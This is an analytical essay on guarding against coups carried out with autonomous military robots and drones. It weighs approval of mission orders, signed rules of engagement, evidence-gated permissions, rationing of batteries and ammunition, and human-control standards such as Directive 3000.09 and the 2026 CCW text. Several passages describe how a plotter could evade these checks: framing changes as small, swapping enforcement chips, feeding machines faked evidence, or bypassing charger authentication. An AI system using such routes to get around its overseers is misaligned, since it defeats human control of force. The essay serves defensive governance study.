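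This problem would be worse with robots. Guard members who had been directing traffic needed time to collect riot gear and hear a briefing, but robots could leave within minutes, so almost all of the delay would come from waiting for approval.

The Hill's *Pentagon watchdog raises questions over retired DC Guard commander's account* reports that the inspector general recommended the Pentagon consider writing a plan for how it and the Guard would respond to major unrest in the capital. For autonomous forces, this could become a rescue mission that the approvers sign in advance and that starts when the legislature asks for it. A plotter could try to start such a mission by staging an emergency, so the power to start it should belong to the legislature rather than the president. Even then, the response might be slow. Sund's first request went through Congress's own board, and he was still asking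 almost an hour later.

### "Secure the capital"

Suppose the approvers receive an order to secure the legislature and its grounds until 6 a.m. with 150 machines and no firearms. In Washington in January 2021, this order would have sent a rescue. In Seoul in December 2024, a general could have submitted the same words for the troops who were meant to keep the Assembly from voting. The two missions differ in whom the machines let into the building, which the order doesn't specify. A panel checking each line would have found nothing wrong in either city, because the building is real, the period is short, the number of machines is moderate and the force is mild.

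The statement of purpose in a mission order should reveal the mission's real aim, but the commander writes it himself, and under American doctrine it should be no longer than a brief paragraph. A commander plotting a coup would write a convincing one. Davidson and colleagues expect that military leaders could use AI to craft justifications that lead military AI systems to support a coup, and human approvers would read the same justifications. Longview Philanthropy raises a related question, whether an AI system should refuse a "facially valid order", one that appears lawful, because it believes a court would later strike the order down. Human approvers face the same question, and the commander usually controls what they know about the emergency, which makes it harder to answer.

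The approvers could insist that every order for the capital also state what the machines may not do, such as block legislators, judges or journalists at any time. The plotter would then have to break a written rule in public, and the rest of the army would learn something about his intentions. This seems an improvement, and it would not hinder an honest commander. But the plotter can accept the condition at noon, then report a bomb threat at eleven at night and ask for permission to keep everyone out for an hour.

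Under the scheme that Davidson and colleagues sketch, larger changes in objectives could need more approvers, so a leader trying to avoid scrutiny would describe his change as small. If he decides which changes are small, the extra approvers never hear of it. If the approvers decide, they have to read every amendment to every order in the capital during an emergency and recognize which one is a large change.

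## Rules of engagement as the checkpoint

The order to secure the legislature did not specify whom the machines should admit or what they could do to everyone else. Armies settle such questions in rules of engagement, which set when, where, against whom and how force may be used. Unlike an order for a single mission, these rules apply to every mission a force carries out while they are in effect. A government could therefore let commanders assign missions as they like and require several signatures only to change the rules.

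### How the rules work for soldiers

American forces operate under standing rules that date from 2005. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), an Army lawyers' manual, still treated them as current, and the Department of Defense (2023) has released a censored copy. Abroad, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic that no rule or superior restricts. Under a separate set of rules for most land operations inside the United States, a commander needs the defense secretary's approval for any weapon or tactic that the rules do not already allow.

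A commander who needs more latitude asks his superiors for a supplemental measure, a numbered addition to the rules. Some measures require approval from the president or the defense secretary. The released copy includes a sample message in which a task force asks to use pepper spray because of crime in its area. Each unit numbers its messages in sequence, each approval cites the request it answers, and staffs must catalogue both and make sure everyone follows the latest version. Tightening the rules is easier, since a commander at any level may do it for his own troops, as long as he tells the defense secretary when he narrows something the secretary approved.

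No supplemental measure removes a unit's right to defend itself. Commanders have a right and a duty to respond to a hostile act, which means an attack or any force used directly to impede the unit's mission. They may also respond to hostile intent, the threat of imminent force, where imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". The rules leave commanders to judge intent because "no list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". If a sufficiently senior official declares an enemy force hostile, soldiers may attack its members without first seeing a hostile act or hostile intent.

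Air defence units have a simpler system on top of these rules. According to *FM 3-01* (2020), the Army's air-defence manual, a commander sets one of three control states for an area and a period. Under "weapons hold", a unit fires only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", the normal state, it may fire at targets it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. A commander can therefore change how units treat unknown aircraft throughout a region without approving each shot.

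*JP 3-01*, the joint doctrine on air and missile defence, explains that commanders settle these permissions early because incoming missiles leave little time to work out who has authority. A unit that loses all contact with its headquarters continues under the rules and control state it already has. Its commander no longer needs approval for each shot, but the rules about what the unit may shoot at stay the same.

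### Rules as data

A machine needs its rules of engagement stored as a list of permitted actions and the conditions for each. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes a format for such lists and includes an example for software that plans drone missions for a coalition. The example forbids autonomous attacks, refers each choice of target to a person and requires a permanent log of overrides.

Anyone who could secretly edit the list of rules would control the machine. *Governable AI* (2025) describes one way to protect it. A signer plugs a hardware key into a terminal, which computes a hash of the rules, and the key uses a secret number to turn the hash into a signature. The receiving machine computes the hash again and checks the signature with a matching public number. If anyone has changed a word on the way, the check fails and the rules do not load. The machine can also require signatures from a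 set number of authorized people, such as three out of five.

Checking signatures would not stop someone from reloading an old set of rules that the approvers have since narrowed, because the old signatures are still genuine. The machine therefore also needs a version counter that never goes backwards. It must also respond when its authority is withdrawn. Blycha and colleagues propose that a drone's or robot's authority lapse at preset limits when it loses contact, and that an explicit withdrawal stop the hardware as soon as it arrives.

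The part that does the checking may be the weak point. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on chips that enforce rules on AI, lists as an open question how to stop someone from replacing such a chip with an unrestricted one in a war. A plotter with access to a cooperative workshop could try the same swap in peacetime.

How much protection change approval gives also depends on how the rules are written. If a machine may do anything lawful that no rule forbids, as American commanders may abroad, a plotter can look for something the rules omit and do it without asking for approval. If the machine may do only what the rules list, the plotter has to request an addition.

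### Approving the change

A multi-person lock suits changes to the rules of engagement far better than it suits patrols. Rule changes are rare, and software can identify them by comparing the new text with the old. The fleet can keep working under the old rules while people decide, and those rules stay in force if nobody responds. In ordinary times, refusing a change does little harm.

The approvers' workload also becomes manageable. If the border fleet's commander requested two rule changes a week, and five approvers spent three hours on each, they would spend 30 person-hours a week, compared with about 333 a day if they approved every decision.

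Suppose the fleet's current rules, version 7, allow it only to watch vehicles, follow them and report them to border officers. Smuggling has increased, and the commander wants version 8, which would also let the drones detain people. In version 8, "detain" means blocking a vehicle inside the strip for up to 30 minutes until an officer arrives. The change might proceed like this (the details are invented):

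| Stage | Who acts | What the log records | What the fleet may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The commander drafts version 8 | Each changed line and the reason for it | Watch, follow, report |
| Test | An office outside his command runs version 8 on last month's recordings | Every encounter in which the drones would have detained someone | Watch, follow, report |
| Decision | Four of five people must sign: the interior minister, the border police chief, a judge, a legislator from the governing party and one from the opposition | Every signature and refusal, with reasons | Watch, follow, report |
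| Loading | Each drone checks the signatures and the version number | The serial numbers of drones running version 8 | Drones with version 8 may detain; the others still only watch, follow and report |
| End | Any two signers withdraw the change, or 14 days pass | Who withdrew it and when | Watch, follow, report |

The minister, the police chief and the governing party's legislator cannot pass the change without the judge or the opposition. While they deliberate, the drones can still follow a suspicious van until officers stop it, so the delay takes up officers' time and perhaps lets a few vans get away.

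The test may matter more than the signatures. An approver who reads "detain" may imagine smugglers. If the test on recordings shows that version 8 would have stopped 140 vehicles last month, including six ambulances, the approver learns how this fleet would apply the word.

One person could be allowed to tighten the rules, as in American practice, since a mistaken restriction seldom hurts anyone. Machines that guard the legislature are an exception. In January 2021, one official limited the National Guard's weapons with a single signature. A plotter could disarm the legislature's defenders in the same way, so tightening or loosening their rules should require several signatures.

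### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

The signed rules set the upper limit on what a machine may do. How much it should do within that limit at a given moment depends on how reliable its information is. Burak Oktenli, who would require a live person's approval for the most serious acts, addressed this problem in another essay for the Modern War Institute in August 2026.

Oktenli's example is a loitering munition that a commander has cleared to attack within set limits. Its data link drops, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors. The software correctly reduces what the weapon may do. Then a clean position update arrives, or the link returns for a moment. If the software restores permissions as readily as it removed them, either event alone lets the weapon attack again, although little has improved.

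An enemy could exploit a weapon that regains full permission whenever its signal is clean. If a jammer blocks the signal for nine seconds out of every ten, the weapon is allowed to attack during the remaining second, and the enemy chooses when that second comes. If the weapon must have 60 clean seconds before it regains permission, the same jammer keeps it restricted. Thermostats similarly turn the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one so that it doesn't switch constantly.

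Oktenli would have the military do four things, and considers them compatible with DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons:

- Before fielding a weapon, its developers would list the evidence it needs for each kind of action, such as navigating, tracking a target or attacking. Lawyers would review the list.
- If required evidence fails, the weapon would lose the permission at once. It would get it back only through evidence that lasts, independent confirmation, fresh input from an operator or some combination of these.
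- A restored permission would be tied to the evidence that earned it. If the sensor image, the target track, the AI model or the rules changed before the weapon acted, it would have to qualify again.
- Testers would attack the recovery process itself, for example with pulses of jamming, and record when permissions shrink and return.

Oktenli wants recovery rules to vary by weapon. A short-range defence facing a mass attack would need a different rule from a munition flying near civilians.

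One objection is that an enemy would jam constantly to protect whatever it wanted, because bad information makes weapons hold back. Oktenli replies that the enemy is already attacking the sensors and links, and that leaving the weapon's permissions unchanged would not repair them. Planners should decide beforehand what the weapon may still do when its information is bad. It might lose permission to attack but still navigate, track a target, relay data or return to an agreed area. It might keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several of its own independent sensors agree.

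Under this approach, jamming would do less harm, but it would still protect some targets. An army that needs to destroy a bridge today gains little from a drone that keeps watching it. Still, Oktenli would remove only the permissions whose evidence has failed, and a lost radio link need not affect what a drone's cameras show. This would be useful for machines that guard a legislature. If their permission to hold a door depended on their own cameras, a plotter could not remove it by jamming their radios.

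Someone who benefits from the evidence can also fake it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), a paper on software agents that earn more authority by performing well, therefore puts a fixed ceiling on what an agent can earn. It also warns that an agent can regain decayed authority by repeating the behaviour that earned it before. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lets authority rise and fall with evidence, but only up to a limit that the person in charge has declared. Raising the limit takes an explicit decision. If the signers of the border fleet's rules set that limit, a plotter who fed the drones perfect fake evidence could restore their full permission to watch vehicles but could not give them permission to detain anyone.

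### What the rules already allow

The people who sign rules of engagement approve wording that a machine then has to interpret. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives a language model ten rules of engagement for running a military checkpoint. One forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. Another tells the system to fall back on defensive monitoring when intent is ambiguous, and a third prevents operators from overriding the rules. The rules are sensible, but no sensor detects intent. If a camera shows a car speeding up, the model has to infer whether the driver is attacking, panicking or in a hurry.

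Two fleets could therefore operate under the same signed text and treat the same driver differently. A model update could make a fleet more aggressive without changing its written rules, so the approvers would have to treat model updates as rule changes. Oktenli's third measure helps because a new model version cancels any permission that the old version earned. But frequent updates would lead to frequent requests for new permission, and since a judge can't read a model the way she reads a sentence, she would have to rely on tests like the one on last month's recordings.

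Self-defence is a larger gap. According to the Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), imprecise American rules have led many soldiers to believe wrongly that self-defence, an exception meant for emergencies, was the ordinary legal basis for using force in conflicts such as those in Iraq and Afghanistan.

This is especially dangerous near a parliament because the definition of a hostile act includes force used directly to impede the mission. If a robot's mission is to keep people out of a building, a legislator who pushes past it commits a hostile act. Members of South Korea's Assembly pushed through a cordon to vote. The American domestic rules would not normally permit deadly force against them, but they do permit reasonable non-deadly force to accomplish a mission, which would be sufficient to hold enough legislators until the vote had failed.

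A government could remove most of this exception for machines, since a robot has no life to defend. The rules could require robots to retreat or allow themselves to be captured, and in peacetime the government would lose only some stolen or broken robots. Giving up the protection of people nearby is harder. American unit self-defence covers other American forces in the vicinity, so a plotter could regain the exception by placing a loyal platoon among the robots. In war, commanders would want their machines to shoot back.

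The most serious limit is that a plotter may not need to change the rules. Version 7 already lets the border drones follow a politician's car. Detention may not need a new rule either. The American domestic rules already let soldiers temporarily detain people who enter a secured area without permission or refuse to leave it, provided they hand them to civilian police as soon as possible. If securing the parliament's grounds becomes part of a unit's mission, these rules would let soldiers detain a legislator who refuses to leave.

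The signed rules could instead contain specific prohibitions that only the people they protect can lift. One might forbid machines from keeping a legislator out of the chamber unless the speaker agrees. The commander who reports a bomb threat at eleven at night would then have to convince the speaker, who can ask the legislators in the building whether they have seen a bomb. The machines would need a list of legislators, and changes to that list would need the same signatures as changes to the rules. In Seoul, such a rule would have covered the Assembly's doors, but not the staff of the election commission unless its drafters had included them.

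## Ammunition, fuel and maintenance as the checkpoint

Resupply could serve as a checkpoint, because a machine with a flat battery stops even if its software no longer applies its signed rules of engagement. The force would run on what it carries, and someone outside its chain of command would decide whether it gets more. If that person were asleep, under arrest or unwilling, the machines would run out of supplies and stop.

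Rulers who feared their own soldiers restricted their supplies long before armed drones existed. This is part of coup-proofing, the measures a government takes to make a coup by its own forces harder. An officer who wants to march on the capital needs fuel to get there, ammunition to fight the guards, and troops who have practised together. A ruler who distrusts him can keep the ammunition in a depot under another ministry, issue fuel by the day and forbid exercises near the capital. The officer still commands all his tanks, but he can't go far without supplies that someone else has to send.

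### How rulers rationed their own armies

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) compares how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected their rulers. The Saudi air force commonly restricted fuel for training flights, which also limited how far pilots could fly. The regular army lived in purpose-built military cities near the borders. The kingdom placed garrisons of the National Guard, a separate force drawn from tribes long allied with the royal family, between the army and the capital. A rebel brigade would have needed enough supplies to cross that distance and then fight.

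Most research on coup-proofing concerns forces like the National Guard rather than fuel. De Bruin, for example, finds that coups succeed less often against rulers with a second armed force. Quinlivan adds that the army will disregard a rival force unless it has the same kind of weapons. The ruler therefore has to decide which soldiers get the good equipment, which is itself a form of supply control.

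*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that coup-proofing gives rulers time without removing the underlying risk. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) find that the best strategy depends on whether senior officers or lower-ranking combat officers are plotting. These studies don't measure ammunition or fuel, so they don't estimate how many coups limits on supplies have prevented. But rank should matter for supplies too, since a captain has to ask for fuel and a general may command the depot.

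### What the restrictions cost in war

Syria's caution weakened its attack on Israel in 1973. Both Syria and Egypt had just received several hundred T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to the Republican Guard and two divisions that it held back, so the divisions that opened its assault had a careful plan and the advantage of surprise but not the best tanks. Quinlivan reports that the Guard seems to have lost much of its T-62 force in a single attack on the third day.

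The fullest case is Saddam Hussein's Iraq. *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge, 2011) uses recordings and documents from Saddam's government to trace how he ran his army during the 1980–1988 war with Iran. He promoted officers for loyalty, kept battlefield decisions in Baghdad and restricted training. Recruits to the Popular Army, a party militia meant to balance the regular army, usually got about two months of instruction, mostly with small arms. Few officers went abroad to learn to use the weapons Iraq was buying, because Saddam feared they would come back with communist ideas. In March 1987, a commander was still pleading with him to give each battalion a month or six weeks of training.

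By then Iran had captured the Faw peninsula, and Saddam had apparently decided that the Iranians threatened him more than his own officers did. He pulled the Republican Guard out of the front line, retrained it on full-size copies of Iranian positions, and kept firing ranges open day and night. He also let its commanders make more of their own decisions. The Guard grew from about seven brigades to 28, and in 1988 Iraq won back nearly all the land it had lost in the previous five years.

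*The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge, 2013) traces the Guard's improvement to Saddam's changed view of the threat. Iraq's chemical weapons and its arms imports, worth more than three times Iran's, are a weaker explanation, because Iraq had both for years while fighting badly and the Guard outperformed Iraqi units that Saddam had not retrained in the same way. Even while freeing the Guard to fight, Saddam created a new force to protect himself in Baghdad, and after the war he removed much of the Guard's senior leadership.

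The restrictions were tight again when the United States invaded in 2003. A Republican Guard commander needed written permission from Saddam's son Qusay to send a vehicle away for repair, and neither the Guard's divisions nor the regular army could enter Baghdad. Iraq had plenty of ammunition, but some soldiers received only one magazine, apparently because their superiors did not trust them. One Guard division allowed each soldier ten rounds of live-fire practice in the year before the war, while a typical American infantryman fired 2,500 or more. Baghdad fell in three weeks. The shortage of practice explains only part of the defeat, because many Iraqi soldiers went home when they thought the war was hopeless.

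*The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge, 2015) argues that authoritarian rulers who face serious coup threats tend to adopt practices that waste military power. Saddam's reversal suggests that they drop those practices when they fear a foreign enemy more than a coup, and they would probably drop a depot checkpoint then too.

Machines might make this trade-off less severe. Training limits hurt Iraq because soldiers lose skills they don't practise, whereas a robot's skills are stored in files. A government could leave the software for city operations off its border fleet in peacetime and load it within hours if an enemy invaded, but a plotter who obtained the files could load them just as fast.

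### What the force already carries

Small drones look like the best candidates for a resupply checkpoint because their batteries run down so quickly. Suppose that each of the 500 border drones can fly for 40 minutes on one battery and that a coup lasts 12 hours. Each drone needs 18 charges to stay in the air throughout, or 9,000 for all 500. The drones can take off with the first 500 charges on board, so the plotter has to find another 8,500. If technicians swap the batteries by hand at two minutes each, that is 283 hours of work, or about 24 people working for the whole 12 hours. Any of them could walk away, so the plotter would once again depend on other people.

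But if he needs only 60 of the 500 drones in the air at once, he can fly them in turns while the others wait on the ground. The 500 full batteries hold 333 hours of flight, enough to keep 60 drones up for about five and a half hours without recharging. By comparison, the National Assembly in Seoul voted down martial law less than three hours after the president declared it.

The checkpoint constrains a coup only if the force already carries less than the coup needs. For drones, the supply carried is the number of drones multiplied by the time each can fly without resupply. The need is the number that must be in the air at once multiplied by the length of the operation. The table compares the two for several plans, using invented figures.

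| The plan | What the force already carries | What the plan uses | Does the checkpoint stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 drones in the air for 12 hours | 333 drone-hours | 6,000 drone-hours | Yes, after 40 minutes |
| 60 of the 500 in the air for 12 hours | 333 drone-hours | 720 drone-hours | Yes, after about 5½ hours |
| 60 of the 500 in the air for 3 hours | 333 drone-hours | 180 drone-hours | No |
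| The same, with batteries only a quarter full | 83 drone-hours | 180 drone-hours | Yes, after about 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 60 armoured vehicles parked at junctions | Full fuel tanks | Fuel for a short drive | No |
| A robot blocking a door | No ammunition | No ammunition | No |

The last two rows are the most damaging, because a coup requires few shots and depends largely on occupying the right places. An armoured vehicle can drive to a ministry, switch off its engine and block the gate all night. Withholding ammunition would make the occupation less frightening but would not clear the gate.

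The quarter-full row shows how a government could make the checkpoint effective. It could order that batteries never hold more than a quarter of their capacity except on an approved mission. Border drones could still patrol if there were charging docks all along the strip, though each would have to land four times as often. The rule would also limit their range. At 60 km an hour, a drone covers 40 km on a full battery and 10 km on a quarter. If its nearest dock were 200 km from the capital, it could not get there unless people brought trucks and chargers. The Saudi fuel restriction limited aircraft range in the same way, and such limits work without anyone having to interpret an order.

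Electricity, however, is much easier to get than artillery shells. If any wall socket can charge the drones, nothing physically enforces a limit on recharging. To enforce one, the charger and battery would need to check each other's identity, and a plotter with a good workshop and several months could probably build a charger that bypassed the check.

Humans could not feasibly approve every recharge. A drone that flies eight hours a day needs 12 charges, so the fleet needs 6,000 a day, not far below the 10,000 daily decisions that were too many to approve individually. The approvers could instead sign a daily ration for each dock, say 120 charges for a group of ten drones. This is as coarse as approving a mission, but it gives them a number to check. They may not know what a commander means by securing the capital, but they can see that he has requested 2,000 charges there at eleven at night.

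### The F-35 and the supposed kill switch

Spare parts and software updates run out more slowly than batteries. The clearest current dispute about them concerns the F-35, an American fighter that many allied countries fly. In 2025, as relations between the Trump administration and Europe worsened, rumours spread that the United States could remotely disable other countries' jets with a "kill switch". The Pentagon office that runs the programme denied it, as did officials in Belgium and Switzerland, both customers. Belgium's defence chief said that the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft", according to *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*, on the website of Lockheed Martin, which builds the jet.

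The seller and the buyers all have reasons to be reassuring, but outside analysts agree with them. *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps*, from the British defence institute RUSI, states that no such switch exists, and The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) calls the idea almost certainly fiction.

RUSI finds this "only partial comfort", because an American government could still cut off spare parts. EurAsian Times (2026) reports that buyers also worried about software upgrades and mission data files, which help the jet recognize threats. It names Portugal, which backed away from buying the aircraft; Canada, which put its purchase under review; and Denmark. The Pentagon office has promised all users full support, but this is a statement of intent, and the buyers are worried that the United States would still be able to withdraw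 that support.

In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said in an interview that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone", meaning that an owner could remove the maker's restrictions and load other software (quoted in TWZ's *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like an iPhone*). The Netherlands has a strong interest in this being true, because it has retired its older fighters and committed to a fleet of 58 F-35s. The Aviationist points out that outsiders can't verify the claim, and 19FortyFive reports that experts are sceptical because the jet has more than eight million lines of code and a maintenance network run from the United States. Even if Tuinman is right, jailbreaking would solve only the dependence on America for software maintenance that Schneier (2026) describes in *Jailbreaking the F-35 Fighter Jet*, and the jet would still need parts.

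This kind of dependence would do little to stop a coup. A jet that flew yesterday can usually fly tonight, so cutting off deliveries would ground hardly any aircraft overnight. The threat of a cutoff matters more to a usurper who has to hold the country for months, and even then other suppliers may fill the gap. During its war with Iraq, Iran depended heavily on American-made weapons while the United States publicly tried to stop arms from reaching it. Talmadge notes that Iran bought weapons or parts from North Korea, China, Vietnam, Britain and various European companies. Vietnam was especially useful because it had captured large stocks of American parts when it conquered the South. The United States also secretly sent Iran weapons through Israel.

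Ammunition may run short sooner, at least when a regime is shooting at its own people. A defector, General Samarra'i, said the Iraqi army had only a few days' worth of light ammunition left towards the end of the 1991 uprising, though Middle East Quarterly, which reports the claim, calls his record on such matters uneven. If he was right, a locked depot might have mattered in the second or third week of that revolt, but it would take effect too late to stop a coup that succeeds overnight.

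A supplier could deliberately create a faster dependence by designing a robot's software to stop unless it received a fresh digital key every day. Withholding the key would then act as a kill switch with a delay of up to a day. A foreign supplier would have one advantage as the keyholder, because a plotter could not arrest it. But a foreign government could then switch off the country's defences by pressuring the supplier, which is a worse version of the problem that worries F-35 buyers.

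### Hoarding, and the power of the depot

Good commanders stockpile ammunition. In April 1975 Brigadier General Le Minh Dao gathered as much as he could before defending the South Vietnamese town of Xuan Loc. Talmadge describes how his division and some local troops then held off a North Vietnamese corps for 11 days. An inspector who found a similar stockpile in a barracks near the capital would have trouble telling whether the commander was being prudent or planning a coup.

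Stockpiles can also grow out of small errors in the records. A unit that draws 1,000 rounds a month for practice and fires 950 will have 600 spare rounds after a year. This is easier to catch with machines, because each one can log every shot and charge, and an auditor can compare the logs with what the depot issued. The auditor has to work for someone other than the unit's commander and count the actual rounds as well as read the log.

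In war the depots would have to release supplies in bulk, because a drone unit at the front cannot wait for approval of every crate. Its commander could then come home with full magazines and charged batteries. The government could require returning units to hand in their ammunition at a set distance from the capital, and it would at least have some warning if a unit drove past the collection point.

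Whoever controls the depots also gains a new source of power. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, who ran security for Iraq's ruling party, nearly overthrew the government. Quinlivan explains that being the only security chief almost made up for his poor planning and lack of political support. Iraq afterwards created more security agencies so that none had a monopoly. In Syria, the Defense Companies, which guarded the regime under the president's brother Rifaat, were first to get the newest tanks and anti-aircraft missiles. When President Hafez al-Asad fell ill in late 1983, Rifaat commanded the largest force in Damascus. He backed down only after a standoff of more than a month between his brigades and other elite units.

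Splitting the depots reduces this danger but creates another. Suppose the army runs one and the interior ministry runs another. If either may supply the fleet, an enemy can't disarm the country by destroying one depot, but a plotter needs the help of only one depot chief. If both must agree, a plotter needs both chiefs, but destroying either depot is enough to disarm the country. Requiring any two of five depots to agree, much as two of five crews can launch a missile squadron, would fall between these extremes. None of these arrangements prevents a self-coup if the president can dismiss all the depot chiefs that day.

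The machines that guard the legislature also run on batteries, so a plotter who controlled the docks could let them go flat without fighting them or forging an order. The legislature would therefore need its own docks and enough charged reserves to last through a siege. Its guard might then become the best-supplied force in the capital, as Rifaat's brigades once were.

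## Human control standards as a checkpoint

A battery ration limits how long armed machines can operate, and a mission order limits where, but neither makes anyone think about the particular driver or legislator in front of a machine. Lawyers, campaigners and diplomats have argued for more than a decade about standards that would require this, mainly because they fear that autonomous weapons will kill the wrong people. Campaigners for a treaty ask for "meaningful human control", while the American government prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Although neither side had coups in mind, a rule that a person must judge each use of force might also hinder a plotter who wants to send the border fleet to the capital and let it operate on its own.

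### Meaningful human control

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper from a British campaign group, set out the idea in reply to the British government. Ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Yet a defence ministry paper had called it "only a small technical step" to let a drone fire on the basis of its own sensors. Article 36 answered that the promise excluded almost nothing, because even a fully autonomous weapon would have a human who set some parameters of its mission. The group wanted control over each individual attack, with at least three elements:

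- **Information.** The operator and the planners know the target area, why the system has suggested an object as a target, what the mission is for and what the weapon will do there, both at once and later.
- **Action.** A person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

One attack may include several targets. But the group argued that control stops being meaningful when a system carries out several attacks that each need fresh thought about the target, the context and the effects. A later briefing by Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to.

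As the phrase spread, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". This made it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a more general form in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and why others might hold that person responsible. A border drone that lets an ambulance through because the people who deployed it would want that is tracking their reasons, even if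 nobody is watching it. Neither condition requires a person to approve an attack at the moment it happens.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase dates from 2012, and the directive does not define "appropriate". CNAS (2023) noted that the phrase had been central to the American position at the UN, so changing it would have been very significant. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the Pentagon had missed a chance to resolve the old text's ambiguities.

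Most autonomous weapons must pass two reviews by senior Pentagon officials. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. The second review takes place before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the one for research. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people who are not targets, and that lawyers have examined the weapon. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment differ substantially from what the reviewers approved.

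Operator-supervised defences that shoot at missiles and other objects to protect bases, vehicles or ships, such as a Patriot battery, are exempt from senior review. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are also exempt. For all other weapons, the deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need".

The directive's terminate-or-ask rule is less strict than Deveraux describes. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended must end the engagement or get more input from the operator, but it does not have to destroy itself or return to base. A border drone that ended its engagement with one vehicle could keep patrolling.

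For a force that operates continuously, the reviews are coarser than any approval discussed so far. Officials approve a type of weapon once for development and once for service, and commanders may then use it for years under ordinary rules. A border fleet might need a new review before someone adapted it for city streets, since the operating environment would be different. But the reviewers all work for the president, and a president planning a self-coup would call the emergency urgent. Reviewers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct bad behaviour, which could help a plotter with the same access quickly give the fleet a new purpose.

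The directive may not apply to the border fleet. Harvard Law School's human rights clinic pointed out that it binds only the Department of Defense, and that the United States had no government-wide policy for autonomous weapons in law enforcement or border control. The directive does not cover the CIA either. It also exempts unarmed platforms, so a heavy robot with no gun could block a ministry's gate without anyone having exercised an appropriate level of judgment.

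### Congress and Geneva in 2026

On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would put much of this directive into law, making it harder to rescind. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and spells out part of what it means. Operators must receive adequate monitoring data and be able to supervise a system, intervene in what it does, stop it and take manual control. The system must also record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also write the two-stage review into law and create a register of failures and near misses.

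The committee draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds, responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft is not binding until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

The draft bans any use of autonomy or AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The senators could write that ban in one line because a launch is a single act that everyone recognizes, but for all other weapons they had to use the less precise standard of "appropriate".

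The international talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, ran into the same difficulty. CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026 the expert group had a text that its members could accept, and Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to it. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Greece told the group that it preferred the earlier version but could accept the new wording, "control and human judgment", because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

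According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the text defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components, operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by the person operating it. Earlier drafts counted only components functionally integrated with the weapon. Under the looser wording, a network of sensors, software and drones may form one weapon system for one attack and a different one for the next, which may make it hard to say who was operating the system.

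States met in November to decide what to do with this text. Nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding ban on weapons that kill without a human's final order to fire, but the United States and others blocked it. Russia and the United States had argued in March that existing law was enough, ThePrint reported. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the weapons, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the outcome disappointing (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Both can be accurate if the mandate leaves open whether the instrument will bind anyone.

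Even a binding treaty might not apply during a coup, because soldiers who seize a parliament without a fight have not started an armed conflict. A 2001 amendment extends the convention to civil wars but excludes riots and other internal disturbances.

### One strike, one class of target or one operation

The standards differ most in how much one human judgment may cover. The directive distinguishes a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, from a class, such as a model of tank. When an operator authorizes attacks on a class, the machine decides which targets belong to it. The chair of the UN expert group recorded nearly the same distinction in a September session transcribed by the United Nations. On the border strip, "those three vans" is a group and "any vehicle that crosses" is a class. The fleet's standing order names a class, so the fleet is autonomous under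 both texts if its machines can kill, but neither text forbids it for that reason.

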